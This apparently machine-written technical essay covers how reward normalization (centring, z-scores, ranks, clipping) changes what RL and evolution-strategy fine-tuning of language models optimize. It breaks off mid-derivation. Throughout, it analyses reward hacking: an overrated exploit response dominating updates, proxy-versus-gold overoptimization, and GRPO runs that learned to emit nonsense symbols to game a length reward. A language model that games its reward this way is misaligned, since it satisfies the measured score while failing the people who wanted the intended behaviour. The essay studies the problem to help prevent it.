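# How reward normalization changes what policy optimization optimizes

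## Rewards, advantages and the normalization step

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own output instead of on texts to imitate. The model, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt. A scorer gives each response a number, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer is usually a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second network trained on human or AI preferences between pairs of responses. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a set of unit tests, that returns 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

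Trainers rarely use raw reward scores. They subtract averages, divide by standard deviations, cap extreme values or keep only the ranking, and these steps are collectively called reward normalization. Some of them are harmless, but others change what training maximizes, which matters most when the scores contain errors that a policy can exploit. The same issue arose in evolution strategies, an older family of optimizers that try random variations of a solution and move towards the better ones, where it went by the name "fitness shaping". Handbooks tend to treat normalization as a minor technical matter. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, lists it among the implementation details that help stability.

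### From a score to an update

In one training step, the trainer samples a group of G responses to a prompt, scores them, and converts each score into an advantage. Each response has a direction in weight space that makes it more likely. The trainer multiplies each direction by that response's advantage, averages over the group, and moves the weights a small distance in the averaged direction. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down.

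The justification takes three lines. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to a fixed prompt, and r(y) for its reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) r(y),

with the sum over all possible responses. The trainer wants ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest, but cannot sum over every possible text. The chain rule for the logarithm, ∇log π = ∇π / π, gives a way round:

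∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ].

The last expression is an average over responses drawn from the policy, so a sample of responses gives an unbiased estimate of it. The reward enters only as a number, so the scorer can be anything that produces one, such as a neural network or a compiler.

Williams published this rule in 1992 as REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, and the eligibility is ∇log π. The offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference value, now called the advantage. Normalization is a choice of what to use in its place.

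A response's own term in the policy update raises its probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if its advantage is negative. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that, to first order, this term changes the response's log-probability by the learning rate times the advantage times the squared length of ∇log π(y). But all responses share the same weights, so a response with a slightly negative advantage can still become more likely if it resembles another with a large positive one.

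### Subtracting a baseline

Suppose the trainer subtracts a constant b from every reward. This adds −b · E[∇log π(y)] to the expected update, and

E[∇log π(y)] = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are. The baseline b therefore has no effect on the expected gradient. Its effect is on the noise. If a scorer added 100 to every reward, each sampled response would get an upward push of about 100, only the differences between the pushes would carry information, and a small sample would drown them. A baseline near the average reward removes most of that noise. It may vary from prompt to prompt, so long as it does not depend on the response whose reward it offsets.

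The most convenient baseline, the group mean μ, breaks this condition slightly, since it includes the response's own reward. The damage is easy to compute. Split μ into rᵢ/G and the contribution of the other responses. The others are independent of yᵢ, so their part behaves like a constant and vanishes in expectation. What remains is rᵢ − rᵢ/G, hence

E[ (rᵢ − μ) ∇log π(yᵢ) ] = (1 − 1/G) ∇J.

The step keeps its direction but is shorter, by an eighth when G = 8 and by less than 2% when G = 64. To avoid the shrinkage, a trainer can compare each response's reward with the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses. Kool and colleagues proposed this leave-one-out baseline, bᵢ, in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models in *Back to Basics*. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that rᵢ − μ = (1 − 1/G)(rᵢ − bᵢ)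 in every group. The two versions therefore differ by the same factor for every response, not only on average, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference.

In a hypothetical group of eight responses to one prompt, seven are honest attempts, which a reward model scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The eighth is an exploit with a feature that the reward model badly overrates, and it scores 6.0. The scores sum to 13, so the mean is 1.625.

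| Response | Reward | Reward minus mean of the others | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 6.0 | 5.000 | 4.375 |
| Best honest | 1.3 | −0.371 | −0.325 |
| Middle honest | 1.0 | −0.714 | −0.625 |
| Worst honest | 0.7 | −1.057 | −0.925 |

Every honest response, including the best one, has a negative advantage. If the eighth response had scored 1.0, the best honest response would have had an advantage of +0.3.

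The reward model's error causes this, and centring passes that error on without adding to it. Raw rewards would push all eight responses up, the exploit six times as hard as the middle honest one. Because probabilities must sum to one, the exploit would still gain probability from the others. Averaged over many groups, the updates with and without centring point in the same direction.

### GRPO and the five places to intervene

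The algorithm that first made this kind of training popular was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes its baseline from a value model: another network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts at each token the reward still to come. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped it. A value model costs a great deal of memory, and because the reward model usually scores only the finished response, accurate predictions at every token are hard to learn. Their replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives every token of response i the advantage

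Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, with σ = √( (1/G) Σ (rⱼ − μ)² ).

This standardizes the reward, so Aᵢ is its z-score within the group. (Dividing by G − 1 instead of G under the root shrinks every advantage by the same factor.) Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

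*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, argues at some length for replacing the value model with the group mean. It mentions the division by σ in one sentence, where it defines the advantage, and doesn't justify it. A year later, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) challenged that division. It notes that standardizing advantages is an old technique, but that trainers had typically computed the statistics over a whole batch. Computing them separately for each question gives different questions different weights. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps the group mean and omits the division by σ. It also omits GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, a separate source of bias unrelated to the scale of rewards.

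Between the scorer and the weights, then, a trainer can intervene at five points, in this order:

1. Transform the reward: cap it, squash it through a curve such as a sigmoid, or replace it with its rank in the group.
2. Centre it, by subtracting the mean of the group, the mean of the batch or a value model's prediction.
3. Scale it, by dividing by the standard deviation of the group or of the batch.
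4. Clip the resulting advantage to a fixed range.
5. Clip the probability ratio. Trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch, and each response's term then carries the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO and GRPO remove the incentive to push this ratio beyond a narrow band around 1.

The order of these operations matters. Capping the reward at point 1 also lowers the mean subtracted at point 2, whereas a cap at point 4 comes after the extreme score has already shifted the other advantages. The placement of the KL penalty, which has coefficient β and penalizes moving the policy away from a reference model, matters for the same reason. In the usual form of PPO, the penalty is part of the reward, so any later rescaling also applies to it. GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, so rescaling the rewards changes their weight relative to the penalty.

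### The effective objective

Designers of these algorithms usually justify their choice of advantage by its effect on noise. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, instead take the update as given, compute its expectation, and look for a function whose gradient is that expectation. This function, if it exists, is the effective objective.

One case in the paper is a trainer who samples until a fixed number of right answers has turned up and then imitates those. If p is the probability of a right answer, the expected update is ∇p / p, which is the gradient of log p. Plain REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 maximizes the average of p over prompts, whereas this method maximizes the average of log p. An improvement from 1% to 2% on one prompt then counts as much as an improvement from 50% to 100% on another. The two methods can therefore favor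 different trade-offs between prompts when the model cannot do well on all of them, even though they use the same verifier.

Many normalized updates have the same form as that example. For one prompt, the expected update is f ∇m, where m is an average that the policy determines, such as the mean reward or the success rate, and f is a multiplier that the normalization introduces. Both m and f depend on the weights θ. The update f ∇m is the gradient of a fixed function, the effective objective, only if f depends on m alone.

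That dependence on m is enough follows from the chain rule. If f = φ(m), take a function Φ with derivative φ, and ∇Φ(m) = φ(m) ∇m. That it is necessary follows from the symmetry of second derivatives. If f ∇m were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of its j-th component by the i-th weight would equal the derivative of its i-th component by the j-th. The terms with second derivatives of m cancel, which leaves

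(∂ᵢf)(∂ⱼm) = (∂ⱼf)(∂ᵢm) for every pair of weights i and j.

So ∇f must be parallel to ∇m. Wherever ∇m is nonzero, a small change to the weights that keeps m constant must also keep f constant. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) applied the same symmetry criterion to a common form of the policy gradient that omits a discount factor, and proved that this form is not, in general, the gradient of any function.

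The smallest counterexample has two weights, with m = θ₁ and f = θ₂, so the update is the vector (θ₂, 0). Integrating this update counterclockwise around the unit square, starting from the origin, gives −1, because the top edge contributes −1 and the other three edges contribute 0. The integral of a gradient along a path equals the change in the function's value, which is zero around any closed path, so this update is not the gradient of any function.

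Centring passes the test because f is then the constant 1 − 1/G. Any fixed transform u applied to each reward separately also passes, because m becomes the average of u(r), which is the effective objective. In a large group, dividing by σ makes f roughly 1/σ, so this step passes only if σ is a function of m. That is true for right-or-wrong rewards, where the effective objective is the arcsine of the square root of the success rate, but it isn't guaranteed for graded scores.

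As long as f is positive, f ∇m points in a direction that increases m, so with a single prompt the multiplier only changes the length of the step. When many prompts share the same weights, the multiplier also sets how much each prompt counts. Davis and Recht add that a model flexible enough to get every question right reaches the same optimum under any increasing Φ, and they see no reason to prefer any Φ to the plain success rate. An update without an effective objective can still work well. Temporal-difference learning, a classic method for predicting future reward, is not in general a gradient method, yet it converges to a sensible answer under standard conditions. However, Nota and Thomas construct a task in which exact expected updates, with no sampling noise, drive the policy towards the worst behaviour available.

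### Reward hacking and the gold-model experiment

The effective objective can differ from the average measured reward, and the measured reward can differ from what people wanted. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022) call the measured reward the proxy and the intended one the true reward. They define reward hacking as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) restate the formal condition. Two rewards form a hackable pair if, for at least one pair of policies under consideration, switching from one policy to the other raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

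Almost every proxy meets that condition. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. We can therefore predict little about a particular training run from hackability in principle. The outcome depends on whether and how quickly the optimizer reaches policies where the two rewards disagree, and normalization affects both.

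Definitions of reward hacking in a training run use different thresholds. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) call it reward hacking when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the base policy, which in language-model training is normally the model before reinforcement learning. Ono and colleagues use the term when the proxy keeps rising while true quality stagnates or degrades. A run whose true quality improves, peaks and then loses half its gain while the proxy keeps rising is reward hacking only under the second definition. That definition is more useful for comparing normalizations because it includes damage that occurs before a run has lost everything it gained.

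Both definitions require measuring the true reward, and collecting enough human judgments to do so is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a method that many later experiments have copied. They worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 series, and their gold model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, which was not used in the optimization. However, the proxy and gold models are networks of the same kind, and the gold score does not reveal a flaw that both share, even if a human reader would notice it.

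The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which measures how far the distribution over responses has moved. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. For reinforcement learning with PPO, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance.

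A KL penalty raised the proxy score attainable at a given KL distance, but the gold score depended only on the distance, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

They also normalized their reward models, but only after the experiments, shifting each so that the initial policy's average reward was zero. Normalization could not have affected best-of-n whenever it was done, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores to pick the top response. For reinforcement learning, they judged that the scale probably had no effect either, because Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. That reasoning applies only to a factor that stays constant for the whole run, and GRPO's σ changes from group to group.

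Researchers still use this set-up with newer models. Ono and colleagues use it to compare defences against reward hacking, with Dr. GRPO as one of the baselines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it to study how the amount of preference data limits the gain in gold reward, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, a law that fits their measurements with an R² of 97 to 99%. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

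## How evolution strategies reshape fitness before using it

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel introduced evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s. Their programs made a batch of slightly altered copies of a solution, measured how good each copy was (its fitness), kept the best, discarded the rest and altered the survivors to make the next batch. Many modern versions keep one central solution instead and move it towards the better copies. For a neural network, one iteration has three steps:

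1. Add random noise to all the weights, N times over, to get N slightly different networks.
2. Run each network on the task and record its fitness.
3. Shift the central weights along each noise vector, by an amount that depends on that copy's fitness.

Fitness shaping is the choice of that amount.

### The search gradient

Step 3 rests on the same identity as REINFORCE, as Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, show. Let θ be the central weights, s the size of the noise and ε a vector of independent standard normal numbers, so that a perturbed copy is z = θ + sε. The quantity to maximize is the expected fitness of a copy, J(θ) = E[F(z)]. The log-derivative formula gives

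∇J = E[ F(z) ∇log p(z) ],

where p is the Gaussian density from which the copies come. Its logarithm is −‖z − θ‖²/(2s²) plus a constant, so ∇log p(z) = (z − θ)/s² = ε/s, and

∇J = (1/s) E[ F(θ + sε) ε ] ≈ (1/(Ns)) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ.

In evolution strategies, a perturbed copy of the model replaces the sampled response, fitness replaces reward, and the noise vector replaces the direction that makes a response more likely. The algebra of baselines therefore still applies, with the population mean replacing the group mean.

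The two methods differ in what they average over. J is the average fitness of networks with parameters near θ. For small s and a smooth F, it is approximately F(θ) plus s²/2 times the sum of F's second derivatives with respect to each parameter, so J is lower at a sharp fitness peak than at a broad one of the same height. This smoothing matters for the reward-hacking claims below.

Natural evolution strategies (NES) also replace the plain gradient with the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the search distribution. For a Gaussian of fixed width s, this only multiplies the step by s².

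### Extreme scores and selection pressure

Suppose the eight scores in the example group belong to eight perturbed copies of a network, one of which has found the exploit. With millions of parameters, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so a copy's share of the update's squared length is about its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the weights are the centred scores, the exploit's share is 4.375²/22.155, or 86%. The other seven copies, which provide all the batch's information about honest answers, contribute the remaining 14%.

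An extreme score can also end the search early in evolution strategies that adapt the width s along with the centre. In one dimension, the derivative of log p with respect to s is ((z − θ)² − s²)/s³, which is negative for any copy within one s of the centre. A huge fitness on such a copy therefore shrinks the width sharply, and a narrower search finds fewer alternatives. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) said they used ranks because doing so removed the influence of outliers and made the search less likely to fall into local optima early in training.

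Researchers working on genetic algorithms, which breed new candidates from the better members of a population, ran into the same problem decades earlier. In fitness-proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of offspring is its fitness divided by the population mean. The exploit would be expected to get 6.0/1.625 = 3.7 of the eight places in the next generation. If the honest candidates all scored 1.0 and no new variation arose, the exploit's expected share would rise from 12.5% to roughly 46%, 84% and 97% over three generations. Adding 100 to every score causes the opposite problem, because the exploit then gets 1.04 expected offspring and the worst honest candidate 0.99, which makes selection almost random.

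Selection pressure, the advantage in offspring that the best candidate has over an average one, varies widely here. Sigma scaling stabilizes it by giving each candidate 1 + (F − μ)/(2σ) expected offspring, which is one plus half its z-score. Shifting or stretching the scores no longer changes the expected offspring, and the exploit gets 2.3. However, a z-score in a population of N can reach √(N − 1), so a lone outlier in a population of 100 could still get 6.0.

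Linear ranking, which James Baker proposed in 1985, removes this dependence. The best candidate gets a fixed number of expected offspring between 1 and 2, the worst gets 2 minus that number, and the others are evenly spaced between them. If the best candidate's number is set to the maximum of 2, the exploit gets 2 expected offspring and the best honest candidate gets 1.71. Darrell Whitley argued in a 1989 paper that rank-based allocation is best. Ranking lets the designer set the selection pressure directly, instead of having it depend on the units and outliers of the scoring function, as it does with raw fitness.

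### Weights computed from ranks

Wierstra and colleagues brought ranking into the search gradient. They sort the λ copies from best (k = 1) to worst (k = λ) and replace the fitness of the k-th best with the utility

uₖ = max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log k) / Σⱼ max(0, log(λ/2 + 1) − log j) − 1/λ.

For λ = 8 the first logarithm is log 5, so the numerators are 1.609, 0.916, 0.511, 0.223 and four zeros. Dividing each by their sum, 3.260, and subtracting 1/8 gives the NES column below.

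The linear centred ranks come from the formula in *EA4LLM* (2025), a gradient-free method for training language models. The formula ranks the copies from 0 (worst) to N − 1 (best) and gives each one the weight 2 × rank/(N − 1) − 1. Truncation is the old rule of keeping the best copies and discarding the rest. Here it gives the best four copies 1/4 each and the others 0, then subtracts the mean, 1/8, from every weight.

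| Score | z-score | Linear centred rank | NES utility | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (exploit) | +2.63 | +1.00 | +0.369 | +0.125 |
| 1.3 | −0.20 | +0.71 | +0.156 | +0.125 |
| 1.2 | −0.26 | +0.43 | +0.032 | +0.125 |
| 1.1 | −0.32 | +0.14 | −0.057 | +0.125 |
| 1.0 | −0.38 | −0.14 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.9 | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.71 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.7 | −0.56 | −1.00 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
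| Exploit's share of squared length | 86% | 29% | 60% | 13% |

The scale of a column does not matter, because the learning rate absorbs it. Z-scores leave the exploit's share at 86%, because dividing every weight by the same σ does not change their proportions. The three rank-based rules all give the best honest copy a positive weight, but they differ greatly in selection pressure. NES utilities rise steeply at the top, so if the exploit had scored only 1.4, its share would still have been 60%, compared with 29% under z-scores. Ranking makes the pressure independent of the scores, but lowers it only if the chosen weights are flat enough.

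The invariance holds because the weights depend only on the order of the copies. If g is any strictly increasing function, then g(Fᵢ) > g(Fⱼ) exactly when Fᵢ > Fⱼ, and ties stay ties, so replacing F by g(F) changes neither the order nor the update. The next iteration then starts from the same centre and, with the same random numbers, draws the same copies. By induction, the runs with F and g(F) are identical. Z-scores have this property only when g(F) = aF + b with a > 0.

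Invariance protects against errors in the size of a score only when they leave the order of the copies unchanged. An exploit that ranks first gets the same top weight whether it scores 6 or 6 million. The invariance also applies only to transformations of a copy's overall fitness. When fitness is an average over prompts, transforming the individual rewards can change the order. For example, a copy with rewards of 0 and 3 has a higher average than one with rewards of 1 and 1, but a lower average once each reward is capped at 1.5.

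Ranks also need a rule for ties. If all eight copies have equal fitness, plain sorting still gives them weights from −1 to 1, which are pure noise. Giving tied copies their average rank makes all eight weights zero. Because ranking ignores the size of fitness gaps, the update no longer maximizes average fitness and instead follows a quantity related to quantiles.

### Which shaping function works best

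Wierstra and colleagues write that, in their experience, the exact utility function "has not been crucial to performance", provided that it is monotonic and uses ranks instead of raw fitness. They mention that a function that rises linearly with rank would also work. They make this remark in passing, without reporting an experiment, and compare rank functions only with one another.

Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, ran a broader comparison. They evolved neural networks that simulate a training environment. To score one, they trained a fresh agent inside the simulation and measured its reward in the real environment. They tried eight transformations of this score:

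- a linear rescaling to the range from 0 to 1
- linear ranks from 0 to 1
- NES utilities, with and without the final subtraction
- all the weight on the best copy
- the same, but only if that copy beats the current centre
- weights proportional to each copy's margin over the centre, with zero for copies that fall short, in two scalings

About 3,500 evaluations on a 2×2 grid world, across many step sizes, measured how many iterations the search needed to solve the task. None of the rank transformations failed completely. The margin-based weights, which the paper calls "all better", seemed to do best, and the later experiments used one of them.

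That result conflicts with the advice to use ranks, since these weights depend on raw score gaps. If the centre scores 1.0, the exploit in the example group would get 5.0/5.6, or 89%, of all the weight. But Ferreira and colleagues measured fitness in the real environment, so an unusually high score reflected good performance and a large weight was appropriate. The task was also tiny, and good and bad configurations lay close together in the results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about shaping when the scorer has flaws.

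### The return to language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that random search can fine-tune all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Most researchers had assumed that random search over billions of weights was hopeless. The population was only 30, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. The models were tested on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 44.1%. GRPO reached 29.1% with groups of 30 and the same number of sample evaluations.

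Qiu and colleagues shaped fitness with z-scores. They left out the rank transformation to keep the algorithm simple, but noted that including it might improve results. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which studies the range of problems that models can solve, lists both normalizations, crediting ranks to Salimans and colleagues and z-scores to Qiu and colleagues. Several later studies adopted the z-scores.

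Experiments have given conflicting results on whether z-scoring fitness helps. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that z-scored fitness earned higher training rewards than unnormalized fitness at every stage after the start. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) used pairs of opposite perturbations, θ + sε and θ − sε, and weighted each ε by the difference between the pair's two scores. With two pairs per step and right-or-wrong rewards, z-scored runs collapsed towards zero accuracy for three model sizes on two tasks. Without normalization no run collapsed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 55% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

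This is partly because the z-scores of two unequal numbers are always +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between them. Linear centred ranks would give the same two weights. When the copies perform alike, steps weighted by raw differences shrink, but steps weighted by z-scores keep their full size. Z-scoring also gives one of the two pairs a negative weight, even if both differences point towards an improvement.

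The baseline probably accounts for much of the disagreement. Ba and colleagues' raw estimator multiplies each noise vector by an uncentred reward, so switching off normalization also removes the baseline. The differences that Cho and Han use have a baseline built in, because any reward the two copies share cancels. Neither experiment isolates the effect of dividing by σ.

The fixed step size also has a measurable effect in ordinary populations. Squared z-scores always sum to N, so even when fitness carries no information, an update with learning rate α has an expected squared length of α²d/N, where d is the number of weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives this formula and tests it on a model with 4.02 billion weights. With α = 0.00075 and N = 30, the formula predicts a distance of 86.8 from the starting weights after 100 steps, and the measured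 distance was 87.3. GRPO moved only 1.0 and reached 74.5% accuracy on Countdown, against 75.1% for evolution strategies. Almost all of the movement under evolution strategies was therefore a random walk along directions that barely affect the task.

### The claim of less reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also reported that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than GRPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method to answer concisely. The reward was minus the difference in length between the response and a reference answer, and did not measure correctness. The two training prompts were "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8", and a question about whether penguins can fly, with the reference answer "No". They evaluated the trained models on eight other short questions, with 20 responses to each. Both methods sampled 30 responses per prompt and ran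 for 1,000 iterations with four random seeds.

In some GRPO runs, the model learned to output short strings of nonsense symbols. The table lists the configurations that passed the paper's reward threshold, where β is the KL coefficient. The paper reports rewards on a positive scale, and the averages exclude models that hacked the reward.

| Method | Mean reward | KL from the original model | Hacking |
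|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | in some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | none seen |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | none seen |
| Evolution strategies, s = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | none seen |
| Evolution strategies, s = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | none seen |

Evolution strategies reached similar or higher rewards with no KL penalty and less drift. This is suggestive, but four seeds of one toy task are not enough to establish a general tendency. Evolution strategies can also drift more than GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues trained one model on several tasks in turn, with no KL penalty for either method, mathematics training shifted the model's chemistry answers by an average of 0.62 nats under evolution strategies and 0.01 under GRPO.

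Normalization probably doesn't explain the difference in hacking. Both methods used z-scores, although GRPO computed them across responses to one prompt and evolution strategies computed them across whole networks. More importantly, the exploit in this test earned exactly the same reward as the right answer, because any single symbol is as long as "8". It was therefore not an outlier, and neither z-scores nor ranks can separate two responses with equal scores.

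Differences in how the two methods explore are better candidate explanations. Qiu and colleagues point out that GRPO samples every token at random, which makes it more likely to produce a single hacking symbol that training then reinforces. Under evolution strategies, their perturbed networks always output the most likely token, so nonsense appears only if a perturbation makes it the most likely output. Results from Ba and colleagues indirectly support this explanation. They also used z-scores in both methods, but the randomness of the model's token choices fell substantially under GRPO and changed little under evolution strategies.

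Qiu and colleagues' second explanation is smoothing. They argue that a hacked solution usually has poor neighbours, so a method that scores many nearby networks together tends to avoid it. One commenter on a forum post about the work, *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, objected that evolution strategies and RL both estimate the gradient of the same expected reward. Another accepted that wide noise favours broad peaks but saw no reason why hacks should be more fragile than legitimate solutions, and suggested measuring the reward around hacked ones. Whether hacks are more fragile seems to be the crux. A policy of emitting one odd symbol may well break under small changes to the weights, but a habit such as flattery or padding could easily survive them.

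In a third comment's example, one of 1,000 perturbed copies has found a hack worth 100 and the rest score 1, so the hack has the most influence on the update. Z-scores don't prevent this. They give the hacked copy a weight of √999, or about 31.6, and it accounts for 99.9% of the update's squared length. Linear centred ranks would give the hacked copy a weight of 1 and the next copy 0.998, if ties are broken by sorting, and the hacked copy's share would be about 0.3%. The language-model versions that use z-scores therefore lose the protection against outliers for which the field adopted fitness shaping.

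## What an update based on ranks maximizes

An evolution strategy that replaces fitness values with ranks no longer follows the gradient of average fitness. In *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011), Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues worked out what it follows instead. Their framework, information-geometric optimization (IGO), covers any method that samples candidates from an adjustable probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The distribution can be a Gaussian over a network's weights or a language model's distribution over responses.

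### A new objective at every step

Let π be the distribution that the weights θ define, and let π₀ be a copy frozen at the start of the step. The quantile q(y) of a candidate y is the probability that a fresh draw from π₀ scores higher than y, so the best candidates have q near 0 and a median one has q = 1/2. A non-increasing function w, the selection scheme, turns this quantile into a weight. Tied candidates occupy a range of quantiles, and each gets the average of w over that range. The step follows the gradient of

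J₀(θ) = E[ w(q(y)) ], with y drawn from π.

Changing θ changes which candidates appear but not the weight each one gets, because q is defined by the frozen copy. If q were defined by the current distribution instead, a candidate's quantile would be uniform between 0 and 1. The average weight would then equal the integral of w for every θ, so its gradient would be zero.

In practice, the trainer estimates quantiles from the sample, giving the k-th best of N candidates the quantile (k − ½)/N. In the example group, the exploit gets 1/16 and the best honest response gets 3/16. Ollivier and colleagues prove that the sampled update converges to the exact one as N grows. A rank-based evolution strategy with a large population therefore climbs J₀, but J₀ is a different function at every step.

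### What is proved about improvement

A higher J₀ means the new distribution does better by the old distribution's quantiles. *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* (Akimoto and Ollivier, 2013) points out that this need not be real progress, since two distributions can each look better than the other when judged by the other's quantiles.

Truncation is the best-understood case. It sets w to 1/q₀ for the top fraction q₀ of candidates and to zero for the rest. J₀ is then 1/q₀ times the probability that π produces a candidate from the old top fraction, and it starts at 1. If J₀ rises above 1, more than a fraction q₀ of new candidates reach the old threshold, so the threshold score for the top fraction q₀ (the median when q₀ = 1/2) cannot have fallen.

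Ollivier and colleagues proved this improvement for infinitely small steps. Akimoto and Ollivier extended it to every step size δ up to 1, for exponential families, a class that includes Gaussians, when the program updates the averages that define the distribution. At δ = 1 the program discards the old distribution and refits it to the selected candidates. For smaller steps they also bound the gain: the probability of reaching the old top fraction is at least

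q₀ · exp( KL · (1 − δ)/δ ),

where KL is the divergence of the old distribution from the new one. If q₀ is a quarter, δ is one half and the KL divergence is 0.1, at least 27.6% of new candidates match the old top quarter.

These theorems assume an infinite population and concern one quantile of the scores, not their average. They also don't cover an ordinary gradient step on a neural network's weights, which are not the averages of an exponential family.

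Steady improvement does not guarantee reaching the optimum, and the proofs of convergence are still incomplete. *Beyond IGO-Flow* (Kimura and Akimoto, 2026) studies truncation weights with a fixed learning rate and a Gaussian that can change its shape, on quadratic bowl-shaped functions. It proves that the Gaussian always shrinks to a point, but the proof that this point is the bottom of the bowl requires assuming that the Gaussian's shape matches the bowl's well enough, often enough. In the paper's ten-dimensional simulations, a narrow Gaussian that started far from the optimum could become severely elongated on the way if the learning rate was large. Quadratic bowls are among the easiest test problems, so theory offers little assurance about rank-based training of language models.

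### Linear weights and the frozen copy

The choice w(q) = 1 − 2q corresponds to linear centred ranks and has a simple meaning. Draw one response from π and an opponent from the frozen copy π₀. The higher score wins, and a tie counts as half a win. A response y wins with probability 1 − q(y), if q includes half the probability of a tie, as the averaging rule requires. Since 1 − 2q = 2(1 − q) − 1,

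J₀(θ) = 2 × (win rate of π against π₀) − 1.

The update raises the policy's chance of beating a frozen copy of itself. At the start of every step the two are identical, so the win rate is exactly one half. The step raises the win rate slightly, but the next step replaces the frozen copy with the improved policy, which returns the win rate to one half. Logging the win rate at the start of each step would therefore show no progress even while the policy improved.

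Linear weights are also unbiased in small groups. A response's linear centred rank is its wins minus its losses against the other G − 1 responses, divided by G − 1. Each of those responses is an independent draw from π₀, so the expected rank of y is 1 − 2q(y) for any G ≥ 2. Under other schemes, the expected weight depends on the group size. For example, if the best response gets all the weight, y receives it with probability (1 − q(y))^(G−1), so a larger group concentrates the reward on rarer successes.

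### Two outcomes, three outcomes and four

Whether a fixed effective objective lies behind these moving targets depends on how many different scores are possible. Suppose first that answers are right or wrong, with success rate p for the policy and p₀ for the frozen copy. The win rate is

p(1 − p₀) + ½[ p p₀ + (1 − p)(1 − p₀) ] = ½ + ½(p − p₀).

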